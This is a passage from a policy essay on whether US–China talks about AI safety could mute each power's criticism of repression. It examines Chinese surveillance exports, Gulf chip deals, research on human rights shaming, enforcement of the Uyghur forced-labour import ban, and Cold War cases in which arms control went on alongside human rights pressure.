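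Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* reports that these governments use Geedge's systems to watch internet traffic, filter content, block virtual private networks and carry out targeted shutdowns. Operators in Myanmar can reportedly monitor as many as 81 million connections at once, though a single phone may open dozens. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge's staff manage clients' systems remotely from China, and that students at a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory receive data on the clients' internet users.

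Geedge also runs test projects in Xinjiang to improve its products. An American sanction on the company would therefore challenge repression both in China and in its client states, and an American promise not to challenge repression in Xinjiang would also protect Geedge's foreign business.

### Chips and data centres from the United States

The United States has made large AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which both rely on it for defence. Both governments imprison their critics. In July 2024 an Emirati court sentenced 43 people to life in a mass trial of dissidents, and Saudi courts have sentenced people to several decades in prison for social media posts.

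Under agreements from Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Some American officials thought the security conditions were not detailed enough for a region with close ties to Beijing, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

That November, Washington approved chip exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each for G42 and Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and mentions no human rights requirement. The US and Saudi governments also signed a memorandum on AI while Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was in Washington. Kelley reported in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new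 AI agreement* that the memorandum included a promise to protect American systems from use by adversaries, and that the White House had no further details to give. Trump praised the crown prince's record on human rights during the visit.

Washington went further for the UAE in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. They can also receive, without a licence, some goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that covers police equipment. American officials normally consider whether a buyer might use such goods to abuse human rights when a company applies for a licence to export them, so removing the licence requirement also removes that review.

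The rule has no human rights condition of its own, and its safeguards are mainly meant to stop technology reaching other countries. G42, for example, must become an American company by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep its licence-free status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the UAE's support for American operations against Iran and its commitment to preventing the "diversion and misuse" of American technology, but does not define misuse. The rule leaves Entity List restrictions in force, so Washington could still block sales to a particular Emirati agency by adding it to the list.

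AI chips are a less direct tool of repression than an internet filter. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the advanced chips in the UAE. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest plan with Nvidia are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The Gulf Centre for Human Rights warns that investment in Humain without human rights checks will further restrict what people can say online. In that warning, the Centre does not claim that the Saudi authorities have already used the technology this way.

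### What each power has said about the other's clients

Myanmar's military government relies on Beijing for diplomatic protection as well as internet filters. After the military took power in a 2021 coup, the Biden administration imposed sanctions on the generals and their business partners. In July 2025, the Treasury lifted sanctions on several of those partners without saying why, two weeks after the junta's leader sent Trump a flattering letter. In November, the Department of Homeland Security announced it would end temporary protection from deportation for people from Myanmar, citing the junta's planned elections among its reasons. Washington took both steps long before the AI talks resumed in 2026, so the talks are unlikely to explain them.

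Cambodia, where China has rebuilt a naval base, is a similar case. Washington imposed an arms embargo in 2021 over human rights abuses, corruption and China's military influence, then lifted it in November 2025, probably to draw Cambodia away from Beijing. Competition for a client state can keep both powers quiet about its repression, just as a bargain between them could, because neither wants to offend a government it hopes to win over.

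The United States has kept imposing sanctions in Cambodia, but for reasons other than repression. On 23 June 2026, about six weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing, the Treasury sanctioned nine people and 26 entities allegedly linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate accused of running online scams. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the sanctions were meant to stop fraud and protect Americans. Beijing had little reason to object, because Cambodia had already sent the group's founder to China in January.

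Washington has been much tougher on Iran, which has sold most of its oil exports to China. By May 2026 the Treasury Department was threatening foreign companies that supported illicit Iranian trade, plainly including Chinese buyers. Its stated targets were Iran's revenue and arms industry, though the department also promised in a later release to freeze funds "stolen from the Iranian people". The United States was clearly willing to hurt a government close to Beijing, but it was waging war on Iran at the time, and the sanctions are weak evidence of its willingness to criticise repression.

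Beijing has seldom criticised the Gulf monarchies, whose oil it buys. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, in turn, both signed a 2019 letter to the UN Human Rights Council defending China's policies in Xinjiang. Silence from Beijing about Emirati prisoners would therefore be consistent with its past practice, and would not show that it was protecting its talks with Washington.

Israel is a better test, because it depends on American weapons and Beijing does criticise it. In February 2024 a Chinese official told the International Court of Justice that Palestinians had a right to use force against foreign oppression. That July, two months after the first US–China talks on AI in Geneva, Beijing hosted 14 Palestinian factions, including Hamas, to sign a unity declaration. The talks did not stop China from openly helping the opponents of an American client.

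It is too early to tell whether the dialogue that began in September 2026 has had a different effect. Only about eleven weeks have passed since the New York talks, and the usual sanctions around Human Rights Day are still to come. If this month's sanctions spare governments close to Beijing but hit others with comparable records, that would be some evidence of restraint, though Washington might instead be sparing a country such as Cambodia to win it over.

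### Why a bargain over clients is harder to keep

Criticism of a client usually harms its patron less than criticism of the patron itself. Beijing minds complaints about Myanmar's prisons less than complaints about Xinjiang, so c is smaller in the basic model and mutual silence is harder to sustain. The benefit of speaking may also be smaller, since few American voters reward a president for criticising Ethiopia.

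Washington and Beijing also could not keep the subject quiet by themselves. According to Beraja and colleagues, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 deals for surveillance AI, 2.2 of them with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. About two-thirds of the deals were with companies from other countries. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would not bind those companies or the press. Newsrooms in Germany, Austria and Canada, for example, worked with rights groups to expose Geedge's contracts.

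The two powers would also have to agree on which governments were whose clients. Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, filters its internet with Geedge's equipment and helped found Beijing's World AI Cooperation Organization, but Washington named it a major non-NATO ally in 2004. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States but also has military ties with China. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) quotes Jimmy Goodrich, a technology analyst, saying that Gulf states will always be "hedging their bets". "Leave each other's clients alone" is therefore too vague a rule for a tacit bargain, because both powers could claim the same country. Washington also can't deliberately spare a client it doesn't know about, such as Geedge's unidentified customer.

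Client states can also change suppliers. Lantern (2025) describes how Geedge took over Pakistan's national filtering system from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and reportedly reused some of Sandvine's hardware. It says that Sandvine left in 2023 under American sanctions, and concludes that such sanctions merely make room for Chinese suppliers. But Washington put Sandvine on the Entity List only in February 2024, so the listing cannot explain a departure the year before. Washington listed Sandvine because Egypt had used its technology to censor the web and target activists. Egypt receives American military aid, so Washington was contesting repression by one of its own clients.

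A client government that can switch patrons has some power over both. It can buy from China if Washington criticises it, or ask for American chips if Beijing demands too much. Each patron then has a reason to stay quiet about the client's repression as long as it hopes to keep or win the client. Once the client has chosen the other side, that patron has a reason to start criticising.

Commercial rivalry gives each power a reason to expose the other's sales, though not necessarily for their effect on dissidents. An American company competing with Geedge could warn customers that engineers in China can access their networks and share their users' data. A government that wants to keep its surveillance to itself would take that seriously. Telling the same government that Geedge is good at blocking dissidents would help Geedge make the sale.

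Publicity about repression matters more to companies with customers in democracies. After journalists linked the French company Thales to Geedge, Thales said it had "nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's product (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes*, 2025).

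## What foreign criticism achieves for the people repressed

Unlike Thales, the Chinese police have no customers who might object to a link to censorship. If foreign criticism does nothing for the people they detain, mutual silence does not harm those people, and a government that stops criticising for the sake of safer AI gives up very little.

Dissidents have often thought that foreign criticism helps. In 1975, the exiled Soviet novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn told American trade unionists, "We beg you to come and interfere." Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, opens *Hostile Forces* (2022) with that plea, though the book is largely about how such interference fails in China.

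### Shaming in 145 countries

In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded public criticism by Amnesty International, two Western news magazines and the UN Commission on Human Rights, then looked at two scores for the following year. One measured political terror, meaning killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and the other measured abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections. Critics tend to criticize governments that are already brutal, so she controlled for each country's earlier repression, as well as its wealth, population, wars and type of government.

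Terror did not fall after criticism, and some kinds rose slightly. Each additional source of criticism went with an increase of about 0.05 on a torture scale from 0 to 2. Results for political rights were somewhat better. The basic estimate for the following year is too uncertain to show an improvement, but abuses fell slightly three years after the criticism.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. One is that a president can pass an election law more easily than control every police station. The other is that some leaders hold the election foreigners demanded and then use violence to win it, as Robert Mugabe did in Zimbabwe in 2008. The first explanation hardly fits Xinjiang, where mass detention was government policy, and officials can end a policy they ordered.

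The study does not prove that criticism causes torture. Amnesty may criticize a government just as a crackdown begins, so the worst months would follow its press release even if the release had no effect. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this using factors that should affect criticism but not repression, such as the size of a country's army. For terror, these factors predicted criticism too weakly to show whether criticism caused it. Her data also can't show abuse that the fear of criticism prevented. If a police chief leaves a well-known writer alone to avoid headlines, there is nothing to record. Ending all criticism could therefore do more harm than her results suggest.

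Other studies are more encouraging. Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments repressed less after being criticised. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports that criticism by human rights groups can reduce physical abuse when local groups or outside governments join in. Xinjiang has no independent local groups, so pressure there depends more on outsiders.

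Rochelle Terman argues in Public Seminar that the effect of criticism also depends on the existing relationship between the two governments. Her example is Senator Ted Cruz's 2014 proposal to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate. Some people in China suggested renaming the American embassy's street in Beijing after Edward Snowden, who had leaked US intelligence secrets. A rival loses little by criticising and the target gains little by giving in, so rivals criticise often and to little effect. Friends criticise less but have more success. Terman and Voeten found this pattern in the UN's periodic reviews, although a government can accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

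This makes American criticism of China seem the easiest kind to do without. But if AI cooperation made the two countries less hostile, American criticism might become more effective just as American officials became less willing to voice it.

### What Chinese readers make of American criticism

Criticism can also work through a country's own citizens, who may learn of abuses through it and demand change. In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), Gruffydd-Jones tested this with 1,200 Chinese internet users. Some read an American spokeswoman's criticism of women's rights in China, others read the same words attributed to a spokeswoman for the African Union, and a third group read nothing. Those who read the American version were 6.6 percentage points less likely to think women's rights were inadequate, and 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition to improve them. The African Union's criticism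 had no effect.

The backlash was strongest among people who took most pride in their country. It disappeared after they read another sentence, in which the spokeswoman blamed the government rather than the Chinese people. The evidence for this second finding is weaker, because the same respondents were answering the question a second time and may just have calmed down. Women's rights are also a less sensitive subject than Xinjiang.

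A real event, Barack Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama in July 2011, produced a similar reaction. Afterward, Chinese people who were more patriotic than average became more than 11 percentage points more likely to describe their country as democratic. In 2008, Chinese people had responded to Western condemnation of the crackdown in Tibet with boycotts and marches against the West.

Outside an experiment, though, people can ignore the news. For *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (2026), Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three articles they wanted to read. About a third chose one about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, and these people were less nationalist than the rest. He then gave participants articles at random. The criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among the others, it raised satisfaction with the central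 government by 3 points and with local government by almost 5.

The same unwilling readers who rallied round their government also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into how the authorities had handled the outbreak. A government worried about inquiries might therefore prefer these readers not to see the criticism, even if it makes them more patriotic.

Chinese state media choose which criticism to spread. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reported at least 228 instances of foreign human rights pressure between 1979 and 2011. It favoured criticism from the United States, especially when relations were tense, and preferred general complaints to reports of specific abuses. Its editors apparently expect a vague American attack to help the Party more than a detailed account of what happened to one prisoner. Gruffydd-Jones recommends that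 neutral countries take the lead in criticising China, and that critics name specific abuses and the individual leaders responsible.

Winning over the Chinese public would not guarantee Uyghurs better treatment. Public anger helped bring about a 2015 domestic violence law and limits on the death penalty, but a campaign against detention in Xinjiang could not spread through the Chinese press in the same way.

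### Prisoners released after pressure

Pressure has more visible results for individuals. China released the dissident Wei Jingsheng in September 1993, days before the vote on the host of the 2000 Olympics. Wei credited international pressure with helping to free him, according to Inkstick. Beijing lost the vote, and China detained him again the following year. It released him into exile in the United States in November 1997, two weeks after President Jiang Zemin finished a state visit there.

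Rebiya Kadeer's case shows how a government can use criticism in a negotiation. Police detained Kadeer, a Uyghur businesswoman, in 1999 as she was about to meet American congressional staff. China sent her to the United States in March 2005, shortly before Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice visited Beijing. At about the same time, Washington announced that it would not sponsor a UN resolution criticising China that year. The United States could make this concession only because it still regularly proposed such resolutions. Chinese courts later imprisoned two of Kadeer's sons.

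In March 2015, police detained five Chinese feminists who were planning a protest against sexual harassment on public transport. The women were released on bail in April after several governments criticized their detention, and Gruffydd-Jones thinks international considerations may well have played a part. Quiet diplomacy can also work. Germany, a major trading partner, negotiated for years on behalf of Liu Xia, the widow of Liu Xiaobo, before China let her leave in July 2018.

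On 27 November 2024, eleven days after the Lima summit, Beijing freed three imprisoned Americans in exchange for Chinese nationals held in the United States. Beijing also let Ayshem Mamut, the mother of a Uyghur American lawyer, leave on the Americans' flight, after years of preventing her departure. The two governments had an AI dialogue by then, and it did not stop American officials from asking for these releases.

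Many prisoners have gained nothing from international attention. Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody seven years later. Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist serving a life sentence, received a major human rights award in 2016, and state media used it to attack the West. In the successful cases, Beijing usually wanted something at that moment, such as an Olympic vote, a smooth visit or prisoners of its own. Rewarding releases risks giving a government a reason to keep prisoners it can trade.

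### The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act

Trade bans can cost a company money even if nobody in China hears about them. Since 21 June 2022, American customs officers have had to presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list. This reverses the usual burden of proof, so customs does not have to find a forced worker, which would be almost impossible when inspectors cannot move freely in Xinjiang.

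An importer can challenge the ban in two ways, according to *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026). It can show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, or it can admit the connection and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to work. That is a high standard, and missing records from a single supplier can ruin the case.

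Customs publishes its own statistics, but in January 2026 it changed how it counts shipments. A delivery of shirts, dresses and trousers now counts as three shipments instead of one. *Navigating the Complexities of Forced Labor Laws* (Santos, Rock and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 2025 under both methods. The figures are for US fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| Year | Counting method | Shipments stopped | Value stopped | Shipments denied entry |
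|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Old | 11,816 | $1.78 billion | 6,670 |
| 2025 | Old | 7,423 | $191 million | 6,156 |
| 2025 | New | 22,398 | $191 million | 10,225 |

On these figures, the value of stopped goods fell by almost 90% in a year. Troutman's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) gives a similar number of stopped shipments for 2025, about 7,325, but describes this as more than 50% *above* 2024, so the two law firms disagree about 2024. The Capitol Forum also found a fall, with customs stopping 40% fewer shipments between March and July (apparently of 2025) than in the same months a year earlier. Enforcement has since been fairly steady. McAllister and colleagues put the total from October 2024 to April 2026 at $295 million, which would leave roughly $100 million for the first seven months of fiscal 2026.

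A fall in the customs statistics could mean that customs was neglecting the law or that importers had stopped buying from Xinjiang, leaving customs with less to find. The statistics can't distinguish between these explanations, though Santos and colleagues say that Trump's tariffs diverted much of customs' attention.

Even successful enforcement may only change where the goods go. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found in 2023 that some solar manufacturers had set up separate supply chains, one for the American market without Xinjiang materials and another for everyone else. Some banned material also gets through. Isotope tests reported in 2024 detected traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of the products sampled from American and other retailers.

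Washington has tried to close this gap by pressing other importing countries. In June 2026 the US trade representative found that 54 economies had failed to impose and enforce a ban on forced-labour imports, and that six others had not enforced theirs properly. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) reports proposed tariffs on all 60, mostly of 10% to 12.5%. From December 2027 the European Union will ban products made with forced labour, but its law does not presume that everything from Xinjiang was made that way.

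People disagree about whether the American import ban has improved anyone's life in Xinjiang. Beijing says that everyone in its training centres had "graduated" by December 2019, more than two years before the ban took effect. It describes the programmes that move Uyghurs into factory and farm jobs as voluntary poverty relief. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who works from Chinese official documents, argues that these transfers continued to grow after 2022 and that people cannot safely refuse them. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place. If the camps did shrink, they did so too early for the ban to be the cause, though earlier criticism and sanctions could have contributed.

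The law's design may limit what it can achieve. Giant, a Taiwanese bicycle maker, announced changes to its labour practices within three months of an American order against its products in September 2025. In 2026 customs eased an order against a palm oil producer after deciding that the company had dealt with the problem. A factory owner in Xinjiang cannot get restrictions eased in the same way, because the presumption covers the whole region and the state runs the labour programme. The owner can move production elsewhere, which ends the buyer's connection to the programme but may leave the workers in it with a different employer.

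The law has still survived both Trump's indifference to human rights and the AI talks. On 31 July 2026 the administration made its first additions to the list, adding 43 companies in the largest single expansion so far and bringing the total to 187 (*US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026)). Beijing responded in August with measures against American companies (Lawler (2026), *China responds to expanded UFLPA Entity List*). On 28 October, five weeks after Xi agreed to an AI dialogue in Washington, the administration also listed the genetics company BGI Group and two related firms, according to Newsroom America. Xi still met Trump three weeks later.

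Commercial interest helps explain why. USTR's *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update* (2025) presents the law as protection for American businesses and workers against unfair competition. An administration that cares little about Uyghurs can still enforce it for that reason. This commercial motive makes the law harder to give up in exchange for an AI agreement, but easier to concede in a trade deal.

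### When criticism changes the critic's own country

Soviet criticism helped some people inside the United States during the Cold War. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak traced how Soviet propaganda about lynching and segregation became a diplomatic problem for the US government. American diplomats were trying to win over newly independent countries in Asia and Africa, whose newspapers reported the same stories.

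In its December 1952 brief to the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case about segregated schools, the Justice Department argued that discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made friendly countries doubt American democracy. The court ruled against school segregation in May 1954. Within an hour, the government's Voice of America was broadcasting the news to Eastern Europe.

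The brief shows that foreign embarrassment influenced the administration, though not that it decided the case. The court's opinion doesn't mention foreign policy, and Black Americans had been fighting segregation in court for decades. Washington also tried to protect its image by silencing critics. In 1950 the State Department took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who had criticised American racism while abroad. Dudziak also argues that concern for the country's image favoured legal changes that looked good to foreigners over deeper economic changes.

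Chinese criticism has had no comparable effect in recent years. Beijing gave the police killing of George Floyd enormous coverage in 2020, but Congress did not pass the policing bill named after him. Biden often said that democracies had to prove they could compete with autocracies, mainly to justify spending on infrastructure and technology. The Trump administration skipped its own UN review, which suggests that it cares less about foreign opinion than Truman's did. Chinese criticism may even weaken American criticism of other countries. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) cites research showing that Americans become less willing to condemn other countries when reminded of their own country's abuses.

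Foreign criticism does seem to affect people in China. Gruffydd-Jones found that the *People's Daily* ran almost twice as many stories about American racism in the four weeks after American criticism of China as at other times. He then gave 409 Chinese people a text about either discrimination in the United States or minorities around the world. Those who read about American discrimination became more supportive of protecting minorities in China, by 0.14 on a four-point scale. They were also about 5 points more inclined to say that China discriminated against its own minorities, though that result could more easily be due to chance. A second survey, of 974 people, confirmed that such stories also benefit Beijing, as the share of respondents with a negative view of the United States rose from 59% to 69%.

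These stories are one of the few ways Chinese readers can encounter an argument for minority rights in the official press. In April 2022, during the Shanghai lockdown, state media promoted a hashtag accusing the United States of having the world's largest human rights deficit. It received more than 580 million views in a night, and many users used it to protest against their own government. If Washington and Beijing both fell silent about repression, Chinese readers would lose some of these chances to read about rights and to protest.

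### The silences that cost most

Prisoners probably lose little if a president stops saying that China should respect human rights, because such statements have no consequences and Beijing can use them to rally patriots. They lose more if the president stops asking for the release of named prisoners, since these requests have sometimes worked and Beijing can't use a private request as propaganda unless someone publishes it. But private requests work better when the government receiving them knows that public criticism could follow.

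Quietly failing to enforce trade laws could do even more harm and be harder to notice. The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but an exception for goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity made the ban almost useless. Customs stopped no products under it between 2000 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor*. Congress then removed the exception, and customs has since blocked more products than in the previous 85 years. An administration could make the Uyghur law almost useless too by giving customs officers other work, without repealing or announcing anything.

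If Terman is right that governments listen most to criticism from friends, a great power's silence about its own clients may do more harm than its silence about its rival's. Washington has more influence over how prisoners are treated in the UAE than in Myanmar, and the reverse is true of Beijing. A bargain to ignore each other's clients would silence the less effective critic, when the more effective one is usually quiet already.

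The loss of information may do the most lasting damage. Hafner-Burton took her main measure of terror from the State Department's annual human rights reports, which now cover less than they did. If officials stop documenting abuses, a later government that wants to impose sanctions will have less evidence, and researchers will find it harder to tell what harm the silence did.

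## How arms control and human rights pressure coexisted in the Cold War

From 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles that could have killed most of their citizens. For much of that time, American politicians also publicly demanded that Moscow free prisoners or let people emigrate. Those demands did not wreck the arms talks, which suggests that cooperation on catastrophic risk does not require silence about repression.

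### Jackson–Vanik and the right to leave

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons, in May 1972. Three months later, the Soviet government imposed a tax on emigrants with a higher education. A graduate of Moscow State University had to pay 12,200 roubles, about seven years' average wages. The tax fell mainly on Jews who wanted to go to Israel.

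Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to a trade bill. It denied normal tariffs and government export credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, though a president could waive the ban a year at a time. Clinton could not drop this law's emigration condition for China in 1994.

Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Nixon and Ford, fought the amendment. JTA's *Kissinger; Dire Consequences if Congress Erects Trade Barriers Against USSR* (1974) reports that he warned senators it could end détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs, and make nuclear war more likely. In a statement that September, printed in the State Department's *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974), he argued that Washington should judge Moscow mainly by its conduct abroad, because Soviet society would change slowly, and more easily in a calmer world.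 He did not want to ignore individuals, and he credited American appeals with helping to raise Jewish emigration "from a trickle to tens of thousands".

Congress passed the amendment anyway, and Ford signed it on 3 January 1975. That month the Soviet Union repudiated its 1972 trade agreement with the United States. Freedman (1982), in *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*, argues that Soviet leaders could have accepted Jackson's terms but withdrew because Senator Adlai Stevenson had added a $300 million cap on credits, when they had hoped for up to $40 billion to develop Siberian oil and gas.

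Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, gave up the trade agreement but continued the arms talks. In November 1974, during the quarrel over emigration, he and Ford met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of the next arms treaty, SALT II. Negotiators kept working on the treaty after the trade agreement collapsed.

The totals below show how many Jews left the Soviet Union each year, to the nearest hundred. They come mostly from JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* and the Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights*.

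| Year | Emigrants | Year | Emigrants | Year | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | 1976 | 14,300 | 1982 | 2,700 |
| 1971 | 13,000 | 1977 | 16,700 | 1983 | 1,300 |
| 1972 | 31,700 | 1978 | 28,900 | 1984 | 900 |
| 1973 | 34,800 | 1979 | 51,300 | 1985 | 1,100 |
| 1974 | 20,200 | 1980 | 21,500 | 1986 | 900 |
| 1975 | 13,200 | 1981 | 9,400 | 1987 | 8,200 |

In TIME's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger pointed out that emigration in 1975 was less than 40% of the 1973 figure. But about two-thirds of that fall came in 1974, before the amendment became law. Moscow may have been reacting to the House of Representatives, which had passed the amendment in December 1973. The Arab–Israeli war that October had also made Israel a less attractive place to move to.

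Richard Schifter, a human rights official under Reagan, drew the opposite conclusion in The Forward's *‘American Concern’ Enabled Exodus*. He calculated that average emigration dropped only slightly, from 20,516 a year in 1971–74 to 18,271 in 1975–78. But the yearly totals for 1971–74 average about 25,000, so emigration fell by more than a quarter.

Emigration by the Soviet Union's ethnic Germans is a useful comparison, because West Germany had no law like Jackson's. Freedman reports that 6,517 of them left in 1974 and 5,827 in 1975, a fall of 11%, while Jewish emigration fell by 35%. German emigration then rose to 9,791 in 1976, as trade with West Germany grew. These figures support Kissinger's argument, at least for the first two years. Yet Jewish emigration reached its highest level of the 1970s in 1979, when Jackson–Vanik was in force.

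Freedman's explanation fits more of these years than either man's. He thinks Moscow let Jews emigrate when it wanted something from Washington, such as grain, technology, an arms treaty or weaker American ties with China. In 1978 Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief Soviet specialist, also read the rise in emigration as a bid for better relations, according to JTA's *Soviet Jews and Camp David*. If this explanation is right, the arms talks helped people emigrate.

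The Soviet exit tax shows how hard it is to separate quiet diplomacy from public pressure. Kissinger counted its disappearance as a success for quiet diplomacy, but that diplomacy included passing on a public threat. According to Freedman, Treasury Secretary George Shultz apparently warned Soviet leaders in March 1973 how much support Jackson had in Congress, and four days later they let 44 educated Jews leave without paying.

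Quiet diplomacy can also hide indifference. On a White House tape from that month, Kissinger told Nixon that if the Soviets put Jews into gas chambers, it would not be an American concern. In a defence later published in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Kissinger*, he conceded that his remarks were "undoubtedly offensive" when read decades afterwards, but said they were shorthand for a policy that had helped Jews emigrate.

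### Helsinki and its monitors

On 1 August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered both security and human rights. Brezhnev wanted the West to accept the borders that Soviet armies had drawn in 1945. In return, Western governments obtained a principle on respect for human rights and promises about reuniting families and exchanging information. The Act also required governments to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, so that nobody mistook one for an invasion. This advance notice had much the same purpose as the AI incident channel.

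The Helsinki Final Act included a principle on respect for human rights, but it was not a treaty, carried no penalties, and also forbade intervention in internal affairs. Still, Soviet newspapers printed the whole text, and the signatories agreed to meet again to review how they had carried it out.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to collect evidence of Soviet violations of the Helsinki Accords and pass it to foreign embassies and reporters. Others started similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. The police began arresting members of these groups before the first meeting to review the accords, taking four people, including Orlov, in about a week in early February 1977. A court later sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five years of internal exile. By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still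 active and free, and they disbanded it.

In the short run, the human rights terms helped to imprison the people who relied on them. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the terms mattered in the longer run because communist governments had signed them. On his account, critics could ask those governments to keep their promises, and Western governments found it awkward to ignore violations. Sarah Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) describes how the monitors, a commission that the US Congress set up in 1976, and Helsinki Watch in New York, which became Human Rights Watch, kept attention on the subject. Between 1986 and 1989, Moscow wanted to host a human rights conference, and Western governments used their consent to get prisoners released.

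The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons in the SALT talks, not as part of the Helsinki bargain, so 1977 was a harder test of whether criticizing human rights abuses endangers arms control.

### Carter, Sakharov and the Moscow talks

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and won the 1975 Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights, wrote to Jimmy Carter on 21 January 1977, the day after Carter became president. He named 16 prisoners who urgently needed release. One was Pyotr Ruban, sentenced to eight years in the camps and five in exile for carving a wooden book to congratulate Americans on their bicentennial. Carter replied on 5 February that his administration would seek the release of prisoners of conscience. *Sakharov statements, Oct ’76-Feb ’77* (1977), in the underground Soviet journal A Chronicle of Current Events, contains both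 letters.

Carter thought he could criticise Moscow and negotiate with it at the same time. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told reporters on 31 January that speaking out about Sakharov would not damage talks. On 8 February Carter said that human rights could "legitimately be severed" from arms control.

Moscow disagreed. On 17 February its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, protested American questions about Alexander Ginzburg, one of the arrested monitors. His protest, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*, came close to proposing mutual silence. Dobrynin said Moscow had its own opinions about American unemployment and racial discrimination, but raising them between governments "could only complicate all relations between our countries". Soviet propaganda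 constantly attacked American racism, so the restraint he described applied only to official dealings.

Brezhnev wrote to Carter eight days later. Most of the letter is about missiles, and he objects to American interference and to Carter's correspondence with a "renegade" only near the end (Brezhnev 1977, *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*). On 15 March, less than two weeks before Vance arrived in Moscow, police arrested another monitor, Anatoly Shcharansky.

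The University of Maryland's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977) describes the two proposals Vance brought. At Vladivostok the two sides had agreed that each could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with several warheads. The more ambitious proposal would have cut the overall limit to between 1,800 and 2,000, and the limit on missiles with several warheads to between 1,100 and 1,200. It would also have limited the largest missiles to 150, when the Soviet Union had about 300 and the United States had nothing comparable. The second proposal kept the Vladivostok numbers but postponed any limits on cruise missiles, in which the Americans were ahead, and on the Soviet Backfire bomber.

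Brezhnev rejected both proposals on 30 March. In his memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*, Vance recalled being angry at Brezhnev's vehemence and at the lack of any counterproposal.

The weapons proposals appear in the records as a bigger obstacle to an arms agreement than Carter's letter to Sakharov, though his critics could blame the letter. When Vance previewed the proposals for Ambassador Dobrynin on 21 March, Dobrynin told him that neither offered a real basis for agreement (Dobrynin 1977, *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*, National Security Archive). After the talks failed, Georgiy Arbatov, Moscow's leading expert on the United States, explained the reaction there to Shulman over dinner. His main complaints were about the weapons terms and Carter's statements to the press, according to the Office of the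 Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He called the human rights campaign a background factor, along with new money for American broadcasts to the Soviet Union.

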